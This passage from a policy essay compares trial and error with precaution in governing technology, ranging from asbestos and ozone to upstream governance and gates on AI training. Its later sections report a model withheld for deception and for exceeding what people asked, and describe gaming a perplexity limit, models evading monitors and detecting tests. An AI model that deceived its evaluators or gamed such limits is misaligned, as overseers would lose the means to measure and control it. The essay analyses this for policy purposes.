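He added that the same thing is often both safe and dangerous. Jogging strains the heart during the run but protects it for the rest of the day, so a rule based only on the danger during the run would lead to more deaths. Wealth also protects people from dangers that nobody predicted, because it pays for hospitals, spare equipment and trained staff. A society that spends its money on preventing imagined disasters has less for these protections when a real disaster happens.

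Wildavsky called his alternative resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers after they have appeared. Suppose a government has $100 million and faces ten possible disasters, one of which will happen. A complete defence against any one of them costs $50 million. The government can afford two, so it has a 20 per cent chance of being protected against the disaster that happens. If it instead spends the money on emergency services that halve the damage from any disaster, it prevents 50 per cent of the expected harm. The emergency services would also help with an eleventh disaster that nobody had foreseen.

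The example changes if one of the ten disasters would destroy the emergency services, or if the government knows which disaster is coming. Wildavsky accepted that prevention works better when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it.

The philosopher Robert Goodin had stated this weakness in 1980, in an argument against nuclear power. Trial and error works only if the errors are small and people can recognise and correct them promptly.

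Even then, society survives and learns from mistakes that some individuals do not survive. Companies changed their chatbots after teenagers had died, which may protect other children but came too late for those teenagers. Defenders of trial and error therefore also need to explain why particular people should be harmed so that society can learn.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, but stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

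Their central claim is that AI's effects arrive slowly, even if its abilities improve quickly. Companies must turn a new method into products, and then people and organisations must change how they work. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

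Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One reason was that it used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to make its predictions, which is no use for an early warning. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which gives people time to find other mistakes.

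Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help whether or not they are right about AI, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences for likely targets. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because everyone would then depend on the same few models. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Windows. They call a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero. Jotwell notes that their argument does not apply to laws against AI's present harms, such as deepfakes.

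They also describe social media feeds as a case where learning from mistakes has worked badly. Researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds have done, and regulators have been slow to act. After a car crash, by contrast, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault.

### The critics and the evidence from 2026

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving the hospital. *AI is not normal technology* adds that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. PreventionWeb reports that the European Environment Agency warned in 2013 that technologies were spreading too fast for society to understand their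 risks and respond in time.

By contrast, Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds that the way people are taking up generative AI is ordinary, "boring even". The two accounts are compatible, because individuals can take up AI quickly while most organisations change slowly.

Average adoption of AI hardly matters for deliberate harm. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change. Their case here depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They note that automatic tools have outperformed people at finding software flaws for years, and that free access to these tools mostly helped defenders. But they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and admit that governments have done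 little to protect them. This weakens their case against restrictions, because a government that rejects restrictions and does not fund resilience has neither defence.

The original essay also attributed most of the risk to the use of AI rather than its development. But the Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test, so slow adoption offered no protection. People could still learn from the intrusion because it did little known damage and was soon discovered.

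The AI Futures Project uses Covid-19 to argue that speculative risks deserve early action. In early March 2020, some commentators thought a global disaster unlikely because most predicted disasters never happen. If infections double every three days, a government that waits two weeks for better evidence faces about 25 times as many. The project concedes that other fears, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, proved unfounded. Its example shows that delay is dangerous when a harm grows exponentially, but it doesn't show that harms from AI will grow that way.

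The two camps later found that they agreed on more than they had expected. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI will be a normal technology until it can match the best people at almost everything, and that it would not be normal if it reached that level within a decade. They also agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. Their remaining disagreement is largely about forecasts.

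In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for example because AI systems begin to improve themselves. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they take this possibility seriously and that slowing change can provide valuable time. They doubt that the break has come, because expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had produced. But METR found that research-related abilities are improving quickly, which suggests that such a result may not hold for long. If a break did come, people at AI companies would probably see it first, so learning from mistakes would depend on those companies telling everyone else.

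### Asbestos, ozone and new medicines

Campaigners for precaution often cite asbestos. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898. In 1930 British investigators reported scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they examined. The government introduced dust controls the next year, but only for parts of the industry, and did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. About 5,000 people a year still die in Britain from past exposure.

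By 1930 officials had evidence that asbestos was harmful, but they did too little about it, and the mistake took almost 70 years to correct fully. Manufacturers had money at stake, and workers who breathed the dust in 1930 often fell ill decades later. Asbestos therefore counts at least as much against trial and error as it does in favour of precaution.

Governments dealt with CFCs much better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays before anyone had observed the damage. According to *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Vogel 2003), nearly the whole American aerosol market switched to other technologies within three years. The European Community agreed in 1980 to a 30 per cent cut, which it may have chosen because industry could meet it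 easily.

British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals that caused it. Scientists now expect ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. The correction worked because scientists could measure the damage, few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were available.

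It also took some luck. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that manufacturers might have used bromine instead of chlorine. He thought bromine, which destroys roughly 100 times as much ozone per atom, would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere by the 1970s, before scientists were ready to understand it.

Caution can also delay useful products, as it did with new medicines. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress tightened the rules for drug approval in 1962. Vogel reports that companies introduced nearly four times as many new medicines in Britain as in the United States during the 1960s. Thirteen of the 14 significant drugs in a government study were available in Europe years before they were available in the United States.

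The European Environment Agency argues that the costs of prevention are usually easy to see, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and come later. With the delays to new drugs, the costs of prevention were harder to see. Doctors could identify a child whom thalidomide had harmed, but nobody could name the patients who died waiting for a drug. Vogel's figures do not establish that the 1962 law did more harm than good, since some of the extra British medicines may have been of little use. In 1992 Congress began charging companies fees to pay for more reviewers, which shortened the delays without dropping the requirement for proof.

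### The review of alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution have published long lists of supposed false alarms. Hansen and Tickner checked them for the European Environment Agency's 2013 report. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that someone had described as unnecessary regulation. For each case they consulted international scientific reviews, then national ones, and studied individual papers if there were no reviews.

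A case counted as a false alarm if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met this definition. About a third were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the others were either alarms that had led to no regulation, such as the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, or cases where critics had overlooked a second danger.

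The most costly of the four was the American response to swine flu. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, so the government decided to vaccinate the whole population. The program reached 40 million people before stopping because of reports of a rare nerve disorder, which affected about one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000. The expected epidemic did not occur. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but officials feared that distribution would then take too long.

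The other three were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, delays in approving irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. In two of the four cases, the government handed out a vaccine or encouraged farmers to plant more maize, rather than restricting a technology.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their evidence cannot support so broad a claim. They found four false alarms among 88 cases, or about 12 per cent (4 of roughly 33) if the unsettled and irrelevant cases are left out. Critics chose these cases to complain about, and most come from a handful of books, so neither figure is the error rate of precautionary rules. Finding that rate would require drawing a random sample of such rules and following each one.

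The test also makes false alarms hard to confirm, because scientists can rarely prove that something is harmless. Mobile phones were among the unsettled cases, and in 2024 a review for the World Health Organization concluded, with moderate certainty, that they probably do not cause brain cancer. Even when a risk is real, not every rule against it is justified, since a rule can cost far more than the harm it prevents.

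Some kinds of excessive caution barely appear in the review. It counts slow approval of irradiated food as regulation, but excludes the long pause in building American nuclear plants, partly because no law had ordered it. Its definition also does not easily fit a general approval system that delays many safe drugs. Still, the review shows that many of the critics' favourite examples are poor ones.

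### Which mistakes people can learn from

The table applies the condition for learning from mistakes to effects of AI and neurotechnology. The entries are judgements, and better monitoring could change several of them.

| Effect | Survivable for society? | Noticeable in time? | Correctable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious fault in a hosted chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks using a published model | So far | Usually | Partly: people can repair software but not recall the model |
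| Loss of skills through reliance on AI | Yes | Only if someone tests for it | Partly, while skilled teachers remain |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Uncertain | Partly | Perhaps not |
| Human extinction caused by AI | No | Perhaps not | No |
| Infection after brain surgery | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Tissue damage decades after an implant | Yes | Late | Rarely for existing patients |
| Changed wishes during brain stimulation | Yes | Disputed | Often, by adjusting the device |
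| Misuse of stored brain recordings | Yes | Rarely | Only if no copies remain |

Trial and error works for obvious chatbot faults and surgical infections, where a strict precautionary rule would mostly delay useful products. It could also work for loss of skills if schools and hospitals regularly tested how well people perform without AI, as researchers did in the studies of pupils and bowel examinations.

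It is harder to learn from mistakes when harm appears slowly, because more people are exposed before it appears. Suppose a brain stimulator starts with 1,000 users and the number doubles every year. If a side effect takes one year to appear, 2,000 people will have the device by then, and if it takes ten years, about a million will. Regulators can limit the number of early users and follow them for longer, but this makes other patients wait.

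Mistakes in the use of brain recordings are hard to notice. A woman whose insurer raised her premium because of an old headset recording would probably never find out why, so she could not complain and nobody would learn from the mistake. Precaution is easy here, since a company can delete recordings it does not need.

People cannot correct a mistake that causes extinction, and they may be unable to correct a gradual loss of influence because they would lose the means to do so along the way. A government has to either act on these risks with incomplete evidence or accept them.

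Regulators can sometimes recognise that a step is irreversible without knowing what harm will follow. Chemists knew that CFCs were unusually stable before they knew what CFCs did to ozone, and this stability led Rowland and Molina to ask where the chemicals ended up. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, so a government could require longer testing before publication and apply lighter rules to hosted models.

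## Governing technology while it is being designed

Upstream governance means influencing a technology during research and design. A requirement for longer testing before a company publishes a model's weights, by contrast, takes effect after the company has designed and trained the model. The OECD recommended upstream governance in 2018 because it thought the four instruments were too narrow in scope or came too late. Upstream governance improves on them only if it leads researchers to build something different because of concerns that a safety test or lawsuit would have missed.

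### The OECD's three proposals

Winickoff and Pfotenhauer suggest letting the public help set the research agenda before the research starts. In 2015 an EU project called CIMULACT asked more than 1,000 people in 30 countries what kind of future they wanted. The organisers drew 23 research topics from 179 "visions", and the European Commission included some of them in its research programme for 2018 to 2020. The Dutch government invited residents to send in questions for scientists and received almost 12,000. Officials grouped the questions, 900 people discussed them at three conferences, and a panel of experts then cut the list to 140.

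The OECD chapter recommends test beds for technologies that are developed enough to try out. In a test bed, people use a new technology on a small scale in realistic conditions. A robot for nursing homes would probably be better if patients, nurses and insurers had tried it alongside the engineers. Officials can also use test beds to try out new rules, though according to the chapter, governments have mostly used them to relax existing rules.

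One of its examples is Toronto's waterfront, where Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, announced plans in 2017 for a district with self-driving shuttles and delivery robots. Residents and privacy experts objected to sensors that would have recorded people in public places. Sidewalk Labs gave up the project in May 2020, before building the district, and blamed the economy. The objections came early, but it is unclear how much they contributed to the decision.

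The third proposal is to build values into the design. In nanotechnology, "safety by design" means using what toxicologists know about harmful particles when choosing a material, to keep the hazard out of the product. For AI, the chapter cites more than 100 sets of recommendations from the IEEE, an engineers' association, most of them unfinished in 2018. Technical standards can build such values into many products at once, but the process can be slow, as with the EU's late harmonised standards for AI.

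### The framework of 2024

The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) expanded these ideas into five elements. The table gives one way a government might apply each element while a start-up is designing a headband that measures how well schoolchildren concentrate.

| Element | Possible action on the headband |
|---|---|
| Guiding values | Decide how much of pupils' privacy, if any, schools may trade for better information, before funding the research |
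| Strategic intelligence | Look for similar products abroad and work out what would happen if most schools bought one |
| Stakeholder engagement | Involve pupils, parents and teachers in the design, and stop the company from dominating the discussion |
| Agile regulation | Allow a supervised trial in a few schools, then revise the rules |
| International co-operation | Agree with other countries on standards for storing the recordings |

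The fourth element includes technical standards and ordinary regulation, so part of the framework is to use the old instruments sooner and revise them more often.

Strategic intelligence begins with horizon scanning, the search for early signs of important technologies. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 such exercises from 2020 to 2025 and reports that early signals are hard to interpret. Part of the difficulty is that if important technologies are rare, even a good scanning team will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 new technologies will matter greatly, and the team flags 80 per cent of those 10 and 10 per cent of the others. It will flag 8 important technologies and 99 unimportant ones, so more than nine in ten of its warnings will be wrong. That error rate is acceptable when a warning leads to further study, but it is too high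 to justify a ban.

### Neurotechnology

The OECD first tried this approach on neurotechnology. Its 2019 *Recommendation on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* is meant to guide every step from research through investment to regulation. Its nine principles include putting safety first, protecting brain data and watching for misuse. Thirty-nine countries had adhered to the recommendation by April 2024, but it is not legally binding. It is also aimed at health-related devices, whereas many of the privacy disputes concern headsets sold for games or relaxation.

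The OECD's *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024) turns the principles into 13 goals, with possible actions and examples. One possible action is for developers to hire hackers to attack a device before its release. One example is a French charter on responsible neurotechnology, which 34 public and private organisations had signed by March 2024. Another example, a funding requirement, has more force because a funder can change a project at the design stage by refusing to pay for it. From 2021, some programmes of the US National Institutes of Health, including its large brain research initiative, required applicants to explain how they would include people of different backgrounds, and withdrew any application without such a plan before reviewers saw it.

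The toolkit also suggests that ethics review boards consider mental privacy and freedom of thought. These boards already act early, since an American company generally needs permission from both a board and the FDA before putting an experimental implant into its first patient. However, under American rules for federally supported research, the boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a risk of the research. The OECD's criticism is right in this case, but the problem is that legislators or officials deliberately narrowed what the boards may consider, not that the boards act too late.

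Little of this is compulsory. Nova Policy Network's *Operationalizing the OECD Guidelines for Responsible Neurotechnology* warns that the recommendation may have "no tangible effect" unless governments act on it, and proposes national charters and measures of compliance. The European Brain Council has launched a "Seal of Trust" to accompany a European charter based partly on the recommendation. A seal could influence buyers if someone checks the companies that display it.

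The OECD's 2026 papers extend the approach to other fields. *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology* (2026) uses the five elements to review national policies on engineered organisms and finds that governments apply them unevenly. The OECD and the World Health Organization have also produced a tool, TArGET Health, which the OECD's *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* describes as a structured way to assess the opportunities and risks of new health technologies. These documents cover what governments have set up in much more detail than any resulting changes to devices.

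### A cancelled balloon flight

The best-known case of upstream governance changing a decision is SPICE, a British project that began in 2010. Its researchers were studying whether particles sprayed into the stratosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They planned to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump about 150 litres of water up to it through a hose, to learn how a much longer hose might behave. The water would have had no effect on the climate.

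The public research councils that funded SPICE added a "stage gate", a point at which a project may continue only if it satisfies a panel. The panel met in June 2011 and applied five criteria:

1. The team had identified the risks of the test and could manage them.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team had explained clearly what the project was for.
4. It had described possible future uses and effects, and arranged to keep reviewing them.
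5. It had ways of finding out what the public and other interested groups thought.

The team met the first two, and the panel asked for more work on the other three. That September the funders postponed the flight, and campaigners called for it to be cancelled. In May 2012 the team cancelled it, citing a patent application by people connected with the project and the lack of international rules for such research. Laboratory work and computer modelling continued.

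An ordinary risk assessment would have allowed the balloon flight, because spraying a little water over an airfield is safe. The test was delayed because of the panel's last three questions, which concerned what the research might lead to. The first two would have allowed it. SPICE is therefore good evidence that an early check can raise matters that older instruments leave out. It is weaker evidence that such a check can change the outcome, since the patent dispute might have stopped the flight anyway. It is also debatable whether stopping the flight was wise. At workshops with 32 members of the public, almost everyone was willing to let the engineering test go ahead, although few were comfortable with the technology itself.

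### Social researchers in the laboratory

David Guston's version of anticipatory governance calls for three capacities: foresight, public engagement and integration across disciplines. The science policy scholar Erik Fisher tested integration by joining engineers at work in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado from 2003 to 2006. He regularly asked them what had prompted the decisions they were facing, what they were taking into account, what else they could do and what might follow.

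These conversations helped change the laboratory's safety practices and how a doctoral student grew carbon nanotubes, including the choice of catalyst. In 2009 Fisher began a larger programme, Socio-Technical Integration Research, which placed ten doctoral students in about 20 laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia. Each student typically spent 12 weeks in a laboratory at home and 12 in another abroad, using the same four questions. The students reported that experiments had changed, that materials and waste were handled more safely, and that researchers thought more about the purpose of their work.

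The method is inexpensive, and it covers decisions that no regulator would hear about. The evidence that it works is modest. Nobody assigned laboratories to the programme at random, the visiting student usually both held the conversations and recorded their effects, and laboratories that accept such a visitor may be unusually open to change. Most of the reported changes concerned present hazards such as chemical waste. These changes are useful, but they don't show that an engineer who answers four questions every week can foresee how a technology will affect privacy or employment in 20 years.

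A funder could run a better test by offering social researchers to 40 laboratories, placing them in 20 chosen at random, and asking assessors who did not know which laboratories had them to compare the designs after three years. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer themselves called in 2018 for indicators and for evaluation from the start of each initiative. Without such indicators and evaluation, the staff of an anticipatory programme can count its workshops and participants but cannot tell which technologies it improved.

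### Speculation and public debate

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked much of the ethics behind upstream governance in *If and Then* (2007). He described how people say that a technology would have certain consequences if it became possible, then drop the "if" and treat those consequences as demanding attention now. He argued that because attention is scarce, people who debate imaginary mind-reading machines neglect what existing technologies are doing.

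A long chain of suppositions quickly becomes improbable. If a scenario depends on five developments, and each has an even chance once the ones before it have happened, its probability is about 3 per cent. A committee that spent a year on that scenario might miss an existing problem, such as a company that had stopped repairing its patients' implants.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that refusing to discuss speculative cases would leave society unprepared, and that the stakes matter as well as the likelihood. Neurotechnology has since given both philosophers some support. In 2023 two American teams reported that implants could turn a paralysed person's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute. That would have sounded speculative in 2007, but the devices decode deliberate attempts at speech, not private thoughts. Nordmann's objection is a good reason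 to ask about a technology's next step before its more distant ones. The SPICE panel, for example, could examine the purpose of the balloon flight without predicting the climate of 2100. The objection has less force where waiting for the first real case would be fatal, as with human extinction.

Public debates can give committed opponents a disproportionate voice, and officials remain free to disregard the results. In 2003 the British government held a debate on genetically modified crops, called GM Nation?, and received about 37,000 feedback forms. More than half of the respondents never wanted such crops grown. They had chosen to take part, however, and a representative survey found the wider public much less decided. In March 2004 the government approved one type of modified maize anyway, though the company behind it soon withdrew.

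Organisers can prevent the first problem by choosing participants by lot, as Ireland did for the assembly of 99 citizens that considered its abortion law in 2016 and 2017. The second would be harder to get away with if officials had to answer each recommendation in writing. Neither remedy obliges a government to do what participants want, and perhaps none should, since voters can remove elected politicians but not a panel chosen by lot.

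### Permission to train

A licensing requirement lets a regulator stop a company that wants to continue, which a charter or a conversation cannot do. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an independent body. A licence required before training would resemble the permission a company needs before it tests an implant on people.

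The regulator would need to know which training runs require a licence before they start, when there is no model to test. Most proposals therefore use the amount of computation. For an ordinary language model it is roughly:

computation = 6 × number of parameters × number of words in the training data

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have high-impact capabilities, which brings them under its rules on systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission but does not have to wait for permission.

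A fixed threshold soon becomes out of date. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, the slow end of the range Barnett cites, an equally able model would need only 2 × 10²⁴ operations two years later and would not require a licence. Epoch AI adds that training methods differ in how much ability they produce from the same computation. The most important example is reasoning training, in which a model practises solving problems after it has learned from text.

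Licensing also favours companies that already hold a licence. Between 1950 and 1974, the American airline regulator received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services and approved none. A $20 million application would hardly affect the largest AI developers but would use up a fifth of the money of a start-up that had raised $100 million. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer warn that standards can also reinforce monopolies.

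A high threshold reduces this problem because companies that can't afford very large training runs don't need a licence. The regulator could also charge fees in proportion to computation. A shared ceiling on ability might even help newcomers, since the leaders would have to wait there while others caught up. The danger remains that established companies will help write the test their competitors must pass.

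### OpenAI's gates

Where no licence is required, companies decide for themselves when to stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a model still in development. The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, so the restrictions affected development before release.

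OpenAI later made a stricter decision, confirming on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

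OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 Astra and had a commercial reason to release it. Its decision to hold the model back is therefore evidence that a voluntary gate can stop a product before anyone is injured or sues. But the gate depended on OpenAI's tests detecting the model's deception, and a model that deceived its testers more skilfully might have passed.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how strict the gate was, because "didn't quite meet the bar" does not define the bar. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions made a slowdown unnecessary. Both companies may have been right, because they had different models and safeguards. But without a common measure, nobody could distinguish a safer company from a less cautious one.

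The criteria also become outdated. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers the framework it mostly wrote in December 2023 obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve human control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

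The yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested perplexity a week earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from large amounts of writing. For each word in a test text, the model gives a probability to the word that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

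perplexity = e^loss

Better models have lower loss and perplexity. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

This measure is attractive because there are always more questions to test with. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that it has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate and quotes a METR staff member who prefers it to counting computation because it also reflects gains in efficiency.

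Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but pointed out that loss does not account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models on a general index of ability.

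| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one word in 200 contains a Z, and the company trains its model to give each of those words a probability of one in a billion instead of one in ten. The loss rises by about 0.09 and the perplexity from 4 to 4.4, so the model would pass a limit it should have failed, even though it predicts words without a Z as well as before. Larsen and colleagues still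 think a perplexity limit would do some good, and consider it harder to manipulate than a rule that requires each company to argue convincingly that its model is safe.

A limit could also shift effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among published reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best published models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). On that estimate, a limit would reduce a yearly rise of 20 points to about 10, with a range of 7 to 15. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit made them put all their effort into reinforcement learning.

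Kaplan would add three measures: a model's ability once all its training is complete, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the dangers that matter, but they are harder to obtain. Models can sometimes detect that their behaviour is being tested, and outside assessors cannot always publish the evidence they see inside a company.

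The gate also requires proof of adequate safeguards. If a monitor catches all 300 of the bad actions that testers have planted, it could still miss up to 1 per cent of similar ones, by the rule of three at 95 per cent confidence, and real bad actions may differ from the planted ones. The SPICE panel did not need such figures because one funder was judging one balloon. Rival companies that must trust one another to stop at the same point need something they can all measure, so the problem that weakened risk assessment recurs at an earlier stage.

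### Companies that refuse to stop

SPICE had to satisfy its panel because it depended on public money. In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without any such review. AI developers could likewise bypass a voluntary gate. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit would lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's own framework has included a clause stating that if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

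Gates can reduce risk even if some companies do not adopt them. Suppose five companies each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and a gate cuts this to 0.5 per cent. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 9.6 per cent without gates, 3.9 per cent if four companies adopt them and 2.5 per cent if all five do. But if the fifth company wins customers from the other four, trains larger models and raises its own risk to 8 per cent, the chance of at least one accident is 9.8 per cent, slightly higher than with no gates.

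Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI developers that progress may have to slow, but that any one of them would lose too much by slowing down alone. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development in case this became necessary. The signatories included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

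According to Mink in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, by September Pachocki wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Inspectors could check a reported loss by running the model on text the company had never seen. They would need access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and would have to be sure the company was not training a better one elsewhere.
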